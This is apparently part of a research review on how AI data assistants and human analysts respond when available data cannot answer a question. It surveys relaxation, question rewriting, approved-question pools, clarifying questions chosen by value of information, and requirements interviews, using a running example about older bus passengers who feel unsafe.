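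A more recent system shows what happens when nobody identifies the conflict. *YAC* (Lange, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for finding biomedical data, which 12 experts tried out. If a request is impossible, the assistant can say so and offer alternatives as buttons, and the experts appreciated such messages. But one expert filtered out female donors, later added another filter and was left with empty charts, although each filter was valid on its own. The expert wanted "some suggestions to increase the number of donors", which is what relaxation provides.

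Relaxation can only count conditions, though, and some matter far more than others. The bus data cannot express one condition in the official's question, "because they feel unsafe". Without it, the question is which routes older people avoid, which the assistant could approximate from boardings. Dropping one condition is the smallest possible change, but this condition is the reason the official asked. Mottin and colleagues allow for conditions that the user will not give up, so a system could avoid this mistake by first asking the official which conditions to keep.

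### Rewriting the question

Many questions cannot be broken down into a list of conditions, so somebody has to write a new question instead. In *I Could've Asked That*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called CouldAsk to test whether language models can do this. A model receives a document and a question. If the document doesn't contain the answer, the model has to notice this and propose a related question whose answer the document does contain.

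To see what good rewriting involves, the researchers first had a person rewrite 100 unanswerable questions. Most often, in 44 cases, the person chose the nearest question the document could answer, so "How many schools are in CPS?" became "What kind of schools are included in CPS?" The person made 20 questions more general and 19 more specific, and corrected a false assumption in 17. Even a careful human's rewrite may not help the person asking, since someone who needs to know the number of schools won't learn it from a list of types.

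With the instructions that suited each model best, GPT-4 succeeded on only 26% of the unanswerable questions, Llama 2 on 12% and GPT-3.5 on 7%. The scores combine detection with rewriting, because a model also failed a question if it didn't recognise it as unanswerable. These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how current assistants would do.

In a sample of 100 rewritten questions that still could not be answered from the document, 62% rephrased or repeated the original question. In another 17%, the model changed the subject, for example from a band's most famous song to famous musicians who admired the band. In 14%, it copied a similar-looking passage from the document and turned it into a question without checking that the document contained the answer. The official would notice a repeated or rephrased question because it would leave them where they started,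 but they could more easily miss a change of subject if the new question used the same vocabulary.

CouldAsk's scoring has the same weakness. A rewrite succeeds if a trained classifier labels it answerable and it keeps more than half of the people, places and things named in the original. Zhao and colleagues found that this overlap agreed closely with one person's judgement of which of two rewrites was more relevant. Their deliberate attempts to inflate the scores produced lower scores than ordinary prompting, so the measure is not trivial to cheat. But one of their examples of an answerable, relevant rewrite replaces "When did Chick-fil-A open their first restaurant in Pennsylvania?" with a question about whether the article mentions that restaurant. The person who asked would learn only that the article does not help. For the official, "Which routes do older people use most?" would probably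 also pass, because it still mentions routes and older people and omits only the fear.

### A pool of approved questions

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, takes the idea of alternatives furthest, with a design that answers only questions of a kind that someone has approved in advance. It is based on a sales-data assistant that Wu led at Apple and that ran for about two years. The design works like this:

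1. A language model helps the user fill in what the request left out.
2. Ordinary code compares the request with a pool of question templates, a few thousand in the sales system, with blanks for details such as the product, city and date.
3. If a template fits, the assistant restates the full question and the user confirms it.
4. The code converts the confirmed question into a query, always the same query for the same question, and the database computes the figure.
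5. If no template fits and further questions to the user don't help, the assistant offers the nearest questions that it can answer.

The language model can therefore influence which question the system answers, but it cannot make up the number. The confirmation step would be valuable in the bus case because the official would read something like "Are you asking where concession boardings fell in the month after an incident?" before seeing any routes, and could notice that the question no longer mentioned fear. Wu acknowledges that people may confirm without reading carefully.

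The pool can also reveal problems that aren't apparent from a question's wording. In Wu's example, a user asks for sales at premium-tier and standard stores in one city. Some stores belong to both classes, so adding the two figures would count those stores twice. The assistant therefore asks the user to choose one class at a time. A language model writing its own query might have returned a plausible but wrong total.

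Wu's central claim is that users are better off with a refusal they can see than with a fluent wrong answer they cannot detect, but Wu says nobody has tested this directly. A proper test would put the same questions to both kinds of system and count how often users notice the errors. The team also did not measure how often the assistant answered directly, asked for more details or fell back on suggestions, so it is impossible to say how often the pool failed to meet users' needs.

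The design suits people who repeatedly ask the same kinds of question. Wu concedes that for an analyst exploring unfamiliar patterns, a refusal followed by four alternatives is "not a graceful refusal but an obstruction". The official's question is closer to the analyst's than to a routine sales query. The city may ask it only once, so probably nobody would have written a template for it.

### Showing the data first

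A preview is meant to prevent a failed search rather than explain it afterward. In *The end of zero-hit queries*, Greene and colleagues designed one for a NASA directory of data about global environmental change. Users saw an overview of the directory and the number of results a query would return before they sent it, so they could avoid searches with no results. In controlled experiments with 12, 16 and 48 participants, previews of this kind could speed up exploratory searches, but this does not show that people ended up with better questions.

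Users of newer assistants want something similar. Nine of the 12 experts who tried YAC wanted an overview of what data it had and how the data fitted together. But ten complained that its text responses were too long and hard to scan, and listing one table's fields could produce up to 230 names, so a useful preview has to be selective. For the bus data, monthly counts of boardings on each route would be far more useful than a list of columns, because a month with no boardings would reveal the broken card readers.

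Previews can also hide what the user originally wanted to know. Taylor's inquirers adjusted their questions to what they guessed the library could deliver. A preview replaces the guess with accurate information, so users may adjust their questions more completely. An official who first sees boardings by fare type and incidents by street may start by asking about concession boardings, and the assistant will have no record that the original question was about fear. If the assistant instead refuses a question and explains why, at least the original question remains in the conversation.

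### How the alternatives steer the user

Every alternative on a list can be honest and the list can still favour someone other than the user. In the car example, Mottin and colleagues put the chance that the buyer will give up anti-lock brakes at 30%, and the chance that the buyer will give up the lights at 70%. They assign the Askari a value of 0.48 and the Touareg a value of 0.15, which match each car's share of the combined price of all four cars. Looking only one step ahead, the system compares

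0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144 for giving up the brakes

with

0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 for giving up the lights.

A system working for the seller would suggest giving up the brakes first. The buyer is less likely to agree, and the car costs more than three times as much, but the suggestion is worth more to the seller on average.

Users may not object to suggestions that serve someone else. The step-by-step suggestions that most of the Mechanical Turk workers preferred were set up to favour the seller, and 91% of the workers were very satisfied with them. In a second study, another 100 workers tried different versions without knowing what each was designed to achieve. The version that favoured the seller was the least popular but still satisfied 60% of them on average, compared with 72% to 89% for one that aimed for the best matches. An individual user would probably not notice the difference.

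A city's assistant has nothing to sell, but its list of suggested questions would still be biased towards what the data can answer. "Survey older residents" might be the best next step for the official, but it won't appear on a list of answerable questions. The designer can correct this fairly easily by having the assistant add what data would answer the original question and who might hold it.

The bias can also grow over time. Wu suggests, as an untried idea, letting the recommended questions that users accept guide which templates the team writes next. If officials keep choosing concession boardings because nothing on the list is closer to what they want, the team will see demand for boardings and write more templates about them. A choice from a short list is weak evidence of what someone wanted. The team would learn more from the questions people typed before they saw any suggestions,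 especially the ones the assistant could not answer.

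## How the system decides what to ask the user

An assistant that lists alternatives leaves the official to work out which one fits. The assistant could ask a question first, such as "What will you use the list for?" But questions take the official's time, and many would not change the answer. The assistant therefore needs a way to tell which questions, if any, are worth asking.

### What a question is worth

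The standard tool for this is the *value of information*, the expected gain in the outcome from learning a fact before acting, compared with acting now. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply it to clarifying questions. In simplified notation, the value of asking question *q* is

*V*(*q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) × *B*(*a*) − *B*₀

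The sum runs over the possible answers, and *P*(*a*) is the probability that the user gives answer *a*. *B*(*a*) is the expected usefulness of the best response the assistant could give after that answer. *B*₀ is the expected usefulness of the best response without asking.

Suppose the official asked about unsafe routes for one of two reasons, and the assistant can run one of two analyses. The numbers are invented.

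| Analysis | Worth if the official is siting new lighting (probability 0.6) | Worth if the official is explaining falling ridership (probability 0.4) | Expected worth without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incidents after dark at each stop | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 2. Boardings before and after incidents | 3 | 8 | 5.0 |

An assistant that acts at once should run Analysis 1, which is worth 6.8 on average. If it asks about the purpose first, it can run whichever analysis fits, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 on average. Asking therefore adds 9.2 − 6.8 = 2.4. The assistant should ask if this gain is greater than the burden on the official, including time, patience and any effect on how carefully the official checks the result. The whole gain comes from the four cases in ten where the answer changes which analysis the assistant runs and raises the value from 2 to 8.

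*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general rule. Leaving aside the burden of asking, a question's value is never negative, provided that asking changes only what the assistant knows and the assistant then picks the best available action. The value is zero if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer. For example, asking which department the official works in has no value if every department would get the same analysis, even though the answer might be informative.

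The question's value also depends on whether the official can answer it. If there is a 50% chance that the official has not decided on a purpose, the question is worth only 1.2.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied both conditions in software repair. They had a language model rewrite 500 reports of real software problems, leaving out some of the information. In a sample of 700 rewritten reports, an AI agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model to ask for information that was likely to affect the repair and that the person reporting the problem was likely to have. Most users could answer "What URL appears in the error message?" but not "What internal error handling logic failed?" With a simulated user answering, the small model's questions raised the agent's success rate to 36.8%. GPT-5's questions helped the agent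 just as much, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 per report, compared with the small model's 3.0.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the details people leave out most often are not the ones that matter most. The evidence for this is weak, because they give one kind of detail as missing from 65% of the unclear reports in their text and a different kind in their table, and their estimates of importance have overlapping margins of error.

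### When the data cannot serve the answer

The question is worth less if the boardings data have a gap covering the months when ridership fell. Analysis 2 can then explain little, and its value to an official who wants to explain the fall drops from 8 to 2.5. Asking first yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 7.0, so the question is worth only 0.2. If the burden of answering is 0.3, the assistant should skip the question and run Analysis 1. An official who wanted to explain the fall then gets a list of incidents worth 2, and may never learn about the gap.

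The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the two analyses. Suppose the city could also survey former passengers. The survey would restore the value of 8 for explaining the fall, less 3 for conducting it, leaving 5. Asking first would then yield 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.0, and the question would be worth 1.2. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows for this with its condition that a question has no positive value if the answer doesn't change the system's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its possible actions. The official's answer could lead to a survey, so the question can be valuable even though no analysis of the existing data would serve the purpose well.

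A system that counts only what it can already deliver will therefore ask least about the needs it serves worst. The poorer its ridership data, the less reason it has to ask whether the official cares about ridership. Usage records would hardly reveal the problem, because they would show an assistant that asks few questions and nearly always delivers an analysis, but not which officials wanted something else.

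The assistant could help here by naming the missing data and who might have them, as it could with a biased list of alternatives, but only if its calculation includes that option. The value of doing so is harder to estimate than the value of a chart, because it depends on the city's budget and on whether anyone has the data. The assistant may have to ask the official about those too.

### Training a model to ask

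In practice, an assistant doesn't have a table of probabilities and payoffs. Pranav M R and colleagues instead trained a model on requests where they knew exactly what was missing. They started with very detailed written descriptions of photographs, which a language model split into separate details, such as the colour of a car. They hid between one and 15 of the details from each description, and another model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. The assistant, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, then questioned a simulated user who had the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that this description contained.

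The formula defines a question's value as how much it raises the best expected result, so the values in a conversation add up to the final result minus what the assistant could have produced from the request alone. That starting point is fixed for each request, so rewarding the final result amounts to rewarding the total value of the questions. The assistant also made 32 attempts at each request and learned from how each attempt compared with the average, so it earned nothing extra for a detail it could guess every time without asking.

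In a test on 78 new requests, each model could ask as many questions as there were hidden details. The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. Without any questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. The training was less successful at teaching the model when to stop. When the trained models could choose when to stop, they usually asked too few questions, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

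The researchers then ran a preregistered study (one whose plan is recorded in advance) with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request meant to reproduce it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. An image generator then made one picture from the assistant's final description. Everyone did three rounds with each version of the assistant.

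| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in all questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken (seconds) | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in the text's similarity to the reference description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer matches while answering fewer questions, although each question and answer was longer. The researchers suspect that people stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough, but long questions may also have tired them. The rounds were shorter, so the extra words did not add time overall. The similarity scores come from a model that compares texts and images, so they do not measure whether participants were happier with the pictures.

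The study's biggest limitation for this report is that participants could look at the photograph throughout, so the right answer to any question the assistant asked was on the screen. The study is good evidence that training helps an assistant find out what a user has left out when describing a fixed target. It offers no evidence about users who are undecided, and Pranav M R and colleagues say those cases need further experiments. The study also had nothing like a data limitation, because the image generator would attempt any picture the assistant described.

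The reward also counted every hidden detail equally. Weighting the details by importance hardly changed the results, but a language model had supplied the weights. In the bus case, the single detail that the official cares about fear could easily matter more than a dozen about dates and fare types.

### Asking only if the answer would change the action

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do the calculation during the conversation and need no training. In their question-answering tests, their method, REVOIR, works roughly as follows:

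1. The model lists five guesses at what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
2. It drafts five possible questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the reply that a user with each of those meanings would give, and estimates how good its own answer would be afterwards.
4. It asks the best question only if the expected result, minus the cost of reading and replying, beats answering now.

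A common alternative is to choose the question with the highest *information gain*, the one that most reduces uncertainty about what the user means. In the bus example, learning the official's purpose removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty (the entropy of a 60:40 split) whether or not the boardings data have a gap. But the gap lowers the value of the question from 2.4 to 0.2. A system that chooses questions by information gain will therefore keep asking them when the answers can no longer improve the result. It would also, more or less by accident, discover the purpose that the data cannot serve.

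In tests on ambiguous general-knowledge questions with a small Llama model, REVOIR scored at most 0.55 out of 1 for correctness, after asking the user 5.6 questions on average. The version based on information gain asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54. The difference in correctness is tiny, so the main benefit is that users answer fewer questions.

The benefit was larger in a simulated household, where an agent prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56.0% of those of new users. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked.

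Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort did not have the same effect. The model asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. It seems to have spent the extra effort on composing an answer rather than on checking whether it needed more information.

An assistant can also act first and let the user correct it. When simulated users could do this, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges in total, because a correction supplied much the same information as an answer. This works if users can recognise a wrong answer. The simulated users could, since they had a written statement of what they meant. The official would notice a list for the wrong city but might not notice that a list based on concession boardings is a poor guide to fear. When the data is a poor proxy, asking first is therefore worth more than this kind of calculation suggests. No real users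 took part in these tests, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with them an important next step.

They also acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one question ahead. This can matter a great deal when data are missing, as the version of the bus example with the gap shows if we assume an even chance that the city could run the survey. Asking only about the purpose is worth 0.2, assuming that nobody then raises the survey. Asking only whether a survey is possible is worth nothing, because the assistant still wouldn't know whether one was needed. Asking about the purpose and then, if the official is concerned about ridership, about the survey is worth 0.7. If each question carries a penalty of 0.3, the pair is worth asking, but a system that evaluates one question at a time would ask neither.

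A more basic weakness is that the calculation covers only the purposes on the system's list. If the official wants evidence for closing a route, and that purpose is not among the five guesses, no question will get credit for uncovering it. A second model's list might not include the missing purpose either, since models tend to produce the same interpretations.

### Asking people who have no target

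Open questions can reveal purposes that the system has not guessed. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this on people before either of the studies above. They simply instructed a language model to question the user, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). Depending on the version, the model asks open questions, asks yes-or-no questions or invents examples for the user to judge.

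In one of the researchers' examples, a reader says they like science, especially AI and outer space, and dislike finance, but doesn't mention sport. When the model asks about hobbies, the reader says they play tennis and read a lot about it. A system that worked out only which branch of science the reader preferred would have missed this.

The preregistered experiments covered recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and validating email addresses. Participants spent five minutes answering a language model's questions, writing their own instructions or labelling examples. They then judged a set of new cases, such as 16 articles or 28 situations involving bread, and a language model predicted those judgements using only what each participant had written or labelled. Answering questions led to more accurate predictions than the other two methods for articles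 and email addresses, and about equally accurate ones for the moral cases. Participants also said that answering questions took less effort and brought up considerations they had not anticipated.

This experiment is closer to the official's position than the photograph study is, because the researchers gave participants no target and used the participants' own judgements as the standard. But participants judged the new cases after the conversation. If a question had led someone to form a preference on the spot, the prediction would still have been correct. The experiment cannot distinguish preferences that the questions uncovered from preferences they helped create. It does show that people can give useful answers to a language model's open questions in five minutes.

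### Requirements interviews

Software developers have asked this kind of question for longer. Before development starts, an analyst interviews the client to find out what the system has to do, because the client's first request leaves most of that out. Researchers can write down the requirements in advance, have a language model conduct the interview, and count how many of them it finds. Their results show which kinds of requirement the models tend to miss.

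In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) ran 33 interviews in which GPT-4o questioned students playing a client, either the owner of a hair and nail salon or the manager of three ski resorts. GPT-4o received either a three-sentence instruction or a long one based on published interview guidelines. With the short instruction, it fully recovered 60.94% of the requirements and partly recovered another 12.76%. It was best at recovering functional requirements, which describe what the software should do. According to reviewers' ratings, it made about as many interviewing mistakes as students trained in interviewing. The researchers did not count how many requirements those students recovered, so the 60.94% cannot be compared with a human result.

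The short instruction also led the chatbot to introduce new ideas more often, in 15.3% of its questions compared with 10.4% under the long one. For example, it asked whether the client wanted appointment reminders or a loyalty programme. Korn and colleagues noticed that such suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. In one interview, a student who couldn't say how a customer would make a booking asked for help, and the chatbot described the whole process. A requirement recorded this way may be the chatbot's idea, accepted because the client had no particular reason to reject it. The students had no real stake in the software, so they were probably easier to steer than a salon owner would be.

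*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and stricter test, with 101 requests for websites that leave out a total of 632 requirements. A simulated client has the missing requirements but mentions one only if the interviewer asks about it. Seven models each conducted the interviews, asking one question at a time for up to 20 turns. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, recovered 32% of the missing requirements. GPT-5.2 recovered 13%, even though it used nearly all 20 turns in almost every interview.

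The same test showed that models rarely asked about things the client had already mentioned. GPT-5.2 asked 23 of these follow-up questions and 414 that explored something new. Only 4% of the follow-ups uncovered a missing requirement, compared with 22% of the others. A model that behaves this way might ask the official about maps, filters and export formats without returning to the word "unsafe".

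*From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead authors, describes OntoAgent, a system that gives the interviewer a list of topics. OntoAgent first reads requirements for earlier websites and arranges what they cover in an *ontology*, here a tree of topics. The top level has three branches, which are interaction (how people use the site), content (what it shows) and style (how it looks). Below them are functions such as search, and below those are details to settle, such as how to sort the results. During the interview, OntoAgent picks the unexplored detail that seems most relevant to what the client has said, and a language model turns it into a question. If the client says the site does not need a login, the system drops all questions about logins.

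The researchers compared OntoAgent with other interviewers on the 101 websites, mostly using the same underlying model. The table shows the share of missing requirements that each recovered.

| Interviewer | Interaction | Content | Style | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a basic instruction | 19% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| LLMREI's short instruction | 59% | 51% | 9% | 39% |
| Instruction that warns of common interviewing mistakes | 70% | 65% | 17% | 52% |
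| OntoAgent | 74% | 64% | 55% | 69% |

LLMREI's short instruction did much worse in this test than it had with students, even though the model was newer. One difference is that Korn and colleagues counted every requirement in the scenario, including obvious ones that a student might mention unprompted, while this test counts only those missing from the opening request. The simulated client also discloses somewhat less than people do. When the researchers replayed real interviews with it, it left out a requirement in 13% of the cases where the real participant had disclosed one. The result for an actual client probably lies between the two.

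OntoAgent outperformed the best of the other interviewers almost entirely on style, and did no better on content. This makes sense because style is one of the three top-level branches of its tree, so it is bound to consider the subject. The scoring uses the same three categories, which gives OntoAgent a further advantage in this test. Still, the other models recovered so little about style because they hardly ever asked about colours and layout, although the simulated clients would have answered.

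A list of topics for questions about data would look different. The one Taylor's librarians used included the person's objective and the sort of answer they would accept. An assistant with a similar list would routinely ask the official about the purpose, even if the question's calculated value of information were only 0.2. But a list built from past requests will contain mainly what earlier users asked for. OntoAgent was built using about five past websites of each type and tested on others from the same collection, so it was hardly tested on unusual clients. Six students who tried it with the salon and ski resort scenarios rated it above three other interviewers, at 5.87 out of 7 for effectiveness against 5.11 for the next best. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because only six people took part and they were playing a role.

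### Recovering the limits but not the goal

Another experiment separates the goal of a request from its other parts. *little m* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that turns a description of an industrial process into an optimisation problem. Such a problem has three parts. The *decision variables* are what an operator can change, such as the flow through a pipe. The *constraints* are the limits, such as the highest safe temperature. The *objective function* is the quantity to minimise or maximise, such as the cost of energy.

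The researchers gave the agent 50 cases from textbooks and compared its formulations with reference solutions, scoring each part from 0 to 1. They then withheld information about the structure of the process, its operating limits or its controls. In one condition the agent worked without these facts, and in another it could ask questions. A simulator revealed a withheld fact only if a question was relevant to it.

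| Part of the problem | All facts supplied | Facts withheld, no questions | Facts withheld, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision variables | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.802 |
| Constraints | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.423 |
| Objective function | 0.518 | 0.431 | 0.443 |

By asking questions, the agent regained everything it had lost on constraints and scored higher on variables than it did when given all the facts. It regained only about a seventh of its loss on the objective function. Ye and colleagues conclude that details about the objective are harder to recover by asking.

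This fits the interview results, in which models were better at finding out what a system should do than at learning about clients' more subjective preferences, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not deliberately withhold the goal, so the agent may have had little reason to ask about it. They also scored the objective by counting the symbols and words it shared with the reference, so a correct formula in different notation could score lower. With only 50 cases, a difference of 0.012 between asking and not asking could easily be chance.

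If the pattern holds for data assistants, it would affect the most valuable question in the bus example. An assistant might learn the official's budget, the number of stops and which streets already have lamps, and then calculate where new lights would prevent the most recorded incidents, even though the official might have wanted the lights where older people are afraid to wait.

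## How analysts and clients change questions when data fall short

People were asking analysts for answers long before they could ask an AI system, and analysts often had to tell them that the data were inadequate. Studies of data scientists, researchers and their clients show what people do next. Their responses fall roughly into five groups, all of which were open to the official in the bus case:

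| Response | What the official might do |
|---|---|
| Narrow the question | Ask which routes older people use less than they did, and leave fear out |
| Use a proxy | Treat a fall in concession boardings after an incident as a sign of fear |
| Change the population or pool categories | Count passengers of all ages, or combine several night routes that have few incidents each |
| Get more data | Survey older residents |
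| Give the question up | Choose the routes without the analysis |

### Dropping and merging

Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed nine researchers about their published analyses after reading the papers and code. Of the 190 reasons for decisions they recorded, 39 concerned the availability, quality or amount of data, and eight of the nine researchers gave at least one such reason. Only earlier work (62) and method (48) came up more often.

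One researcher picked out 23 relevant predictors from earlier studies, then dropped seven because he could not get enough data on them. This narrowed his question to 16 possible influences, regardless of which ones mattered. Three researchers pooled the levels of a variable to get a larger sample. If the city pooled everyone over 60, it would have more boardings to compare but could no longer see whether people over 80 had stopped riding.

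Analysts can also pool categories for reasons other than thin data. One participant merged two categories because their effects had turned out to be similar. Basing that choice on the results can lead to false findings, and a reader of the finished paper would see a single category whatever the reason for the merger.

People also narrow a question when fuller data exist but would take too much work or money to use. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resource Rational Dataset Search Interfaces*, surveyed 41 people who work with data and interviewed ten of them. One interviewee chose a tidy source with narrower coverage over a rich but badly structured one to save time. Another settled for a free dataset because its precision was "good enough" and the more precise one cost money. If an assistant tells the official only what the data can and cannot answer, it leaves out how much time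 or money a better answer would take, which the official may also need to know.

### How a car-finance company changed its target

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) give the fullest account of a changing question. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at DataVector (a pseudonym, like the other names in their account), a large US e-commerce and media company, and did more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of notes. The project was for a DataVector subsidiary, CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want to finance a car but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

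Brian, a project manager at CarCorp, wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The business and data science teams turned that goal into four successive questions.

| Question | What prompted it | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Which leads can get financing? | "Quality" had no agreed meaning | Business team |
| Which dealer is most likely to finance each lead? | Dealers had different approval processes | Both teams |
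| Which credit-score range is each lead in? | Few dealers shared their decisions | Business team |
| Is each lead's credit score above 500? | The available ranges overlapped | Business analysts |

The first two questions were attempts to say what Brian's goal meant. Some people at CarCorp thought lead quality depended on salary, while others thought a good lead was someone who wanted a car the dealer had in stock. The business team could agree only that a good lead brought the dealer business. Because each dealer approved different people, the teams decided to match leads with dealers.

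CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 but had little information about which ones dealers had approved, because dealers had little incentive to share it. The data scientists investigated the sources, declared the matching impossible and told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

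Credit scores were an obvious candidate because they strongly influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp could not legally get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. These ranges had already improved its predictions of who could get financing. The business team wondered whether machine learning could predict the ranges for the remaining leads.

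The score ranges came from different companies, and one might use 476–525 where another used 451–500. Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile them when the business analysts suggested using only two groups, split at 500. Market research and word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. But many leads were in the 476–525 range, which includes scores on both sides of 500, and Alex's models could separate those leads only slightly better than a coin flip, at best.

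The team also looked for more data. Marcus, who managed data science projects, found free tax data, such as income, for each zip code, but it did not improve the models. The credit bureau Experian sold more detailed data. Alex said he could not tell whether it would help until the company had bought it, and the company had no reason to buy it unless it would help. Cliff, the director of data science, told Alex and Marcus to work it out from Experian's online description. Alex was not convinced, the company did not buy the data, and the project stopped two months later.

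In the loop, the data scientists mostly detected and reported limits that ruled questions out, and their clients on the business side did most of the reformulating. The clients' knowledge of the business made a score of 500 look like a reasonable target. It also made the change easy to accept, although the new question no longer mentioned dealers.

By the end, at least one person, the business analyst Ron, was judging the project by the proxy. He attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling people with bad credit apart, since there are "a thousand reasons" for having it. That explains why the team could not classify credit scores, but not why CarCorp could not improve its leads, which was what Brian had asked for.

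The change would also have affected the people seeking loans. Under the matching question, someone with a score of 480 might have reached a dealer who had financed similar people, but with the threshold at 500, CarCorp might not have sent that person's details to any dealer. Matching would have reproduced whatever biases dealers already had, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that it was fairer. They report that the teams did not explicitly debate these consequences.

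One of the researchers was inside the company, so the account doesn't depend only on what people remembered or chose to admit. But it covers a single project, which Passi and Barocas chose because the changes to its question were especially visible. They observed similar dynamics in several other projects but don't say how often a question changed this much.

### Checking a proxy against better data

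A proxy is less risky if someone can test it on a few cases where the real quantity is known. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what a model should predict. One wanted to know whether changes to an online learning platform had helped struggling readers, but had proper test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team estimated pupils' reading ability from their performance on an early lesson, then checked the estimates against the scores it had.

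The city could similarly survey passengers on three or four routes and check whether concession boardings had fallen most where older people said they were afraid. This would cost much less than surveying the whole city, and the official might learn that the proxy was useless before anyone spent the safety budget.

Another data scientist, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, started with heart disease, found it too hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. Kidney function was so closely related to the biological measurements already in the data that the model may have been predicting something the data more or less contained. The data scientist accepted this because the purpose was to demonstrate a new method, but said the problem would have mattered more in a clinic.

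Guerdan and colleagues found that participants were often flexible about validity (whether a model measures what they care about) but stricter about how accurately it predicts. One would proceed with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that accuracy is easier to enforce because it is a single number, while judging validity requires several kinds of evidence. If so, analysts will tend to choose targets they can predict accurately over more relevant ones they can't.

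### Getting more data or stopping

More data would often be the best remedy, but people have good reasons not to collect them. Three of the researchers whom Liu, Althoff and Heer interviewed said that collecting more was too costly or infeasible. The data scientist with the reading scores would not have recommended more tests even if schools had allowed them, because testing would take up pupils' time. Sometimes a person only has to ask whether the data already exist. One participant in the survey by Liu, Xia and colleagues contacted a data provider to find out whether it had collected something that was unlikely to exist anywhere else.

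Giving up a question can be the right decision even when a model appears to work. One data scientist in the study by Guerdan and colleagues was building a model to identify patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results accurately. However, the data scientist realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic would use the model on everyone. The accuracy score could not reveal this problem. The team considered several workarounds but found none feasible, so the data scientist ended the project despite strong support for it.

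People probably abandon questions more often than these studies suggest. Liu, Althoff and Heer recruited researchers who had published their analyses, so questions they had abandoned altogether were unlikely to come up.

Analysts can also keep the question and disclose the flaw. A participant who worked in the media told Liu, Xia and colleagues that if a flawed dataset was the only one available, "I could write a story but warn readers". This suits readers who can weigh the warning, but it would help the official less, because the city still has to choose between routes.

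### Questions that people later preferred

Teams sometimes change their question even after finding an answer. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations*, interviewed 16 data scientists and six biomedical scientists about 26 projects. They classified each project by whether the team set out to find the right answer or to ask the right question, and by what it ended up doing. They list 22 projects in which the team set out to find an answer. In nine, the team kept to that aim; in ten, it found an answer and then looked for the right question; and in three, it looked for the right question instead.

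The classification is fairly coarse. One of the nine projects classed as keeping to their aim concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It began as a plan for allocating treatment resources, but the data scientists turned it into a prediction of how long patients would live. While they worked on missing information and the definition of mortality, their biomedical colleagues raised new questions about how the disease progresses. One data scientist said the team was "lost in which model to build".

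Two other projects show why it matters who calls a question better, and for what reason:

- A team studying addiction moved on to overdose, abuse and dependence, and then to differences between types of morphine. Its data scientist said the question depended on "the ground truth we actually have from the data".
- A team studying stress began by asking what stress is and what causes it. It later decided to study stress related to disease and to build applications for monitoring it. The biomedical scientist who managed the project called this "a much better question" because it would have more impact.

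In the first project, the data influenced the change, but the data scientist described the new questions as different rather than better. In the second, the manager preferred the new question for its practical value and did not mention a data limitation. So neither case shows that a data limitation led to a better question, although that may well have happened in other projects.

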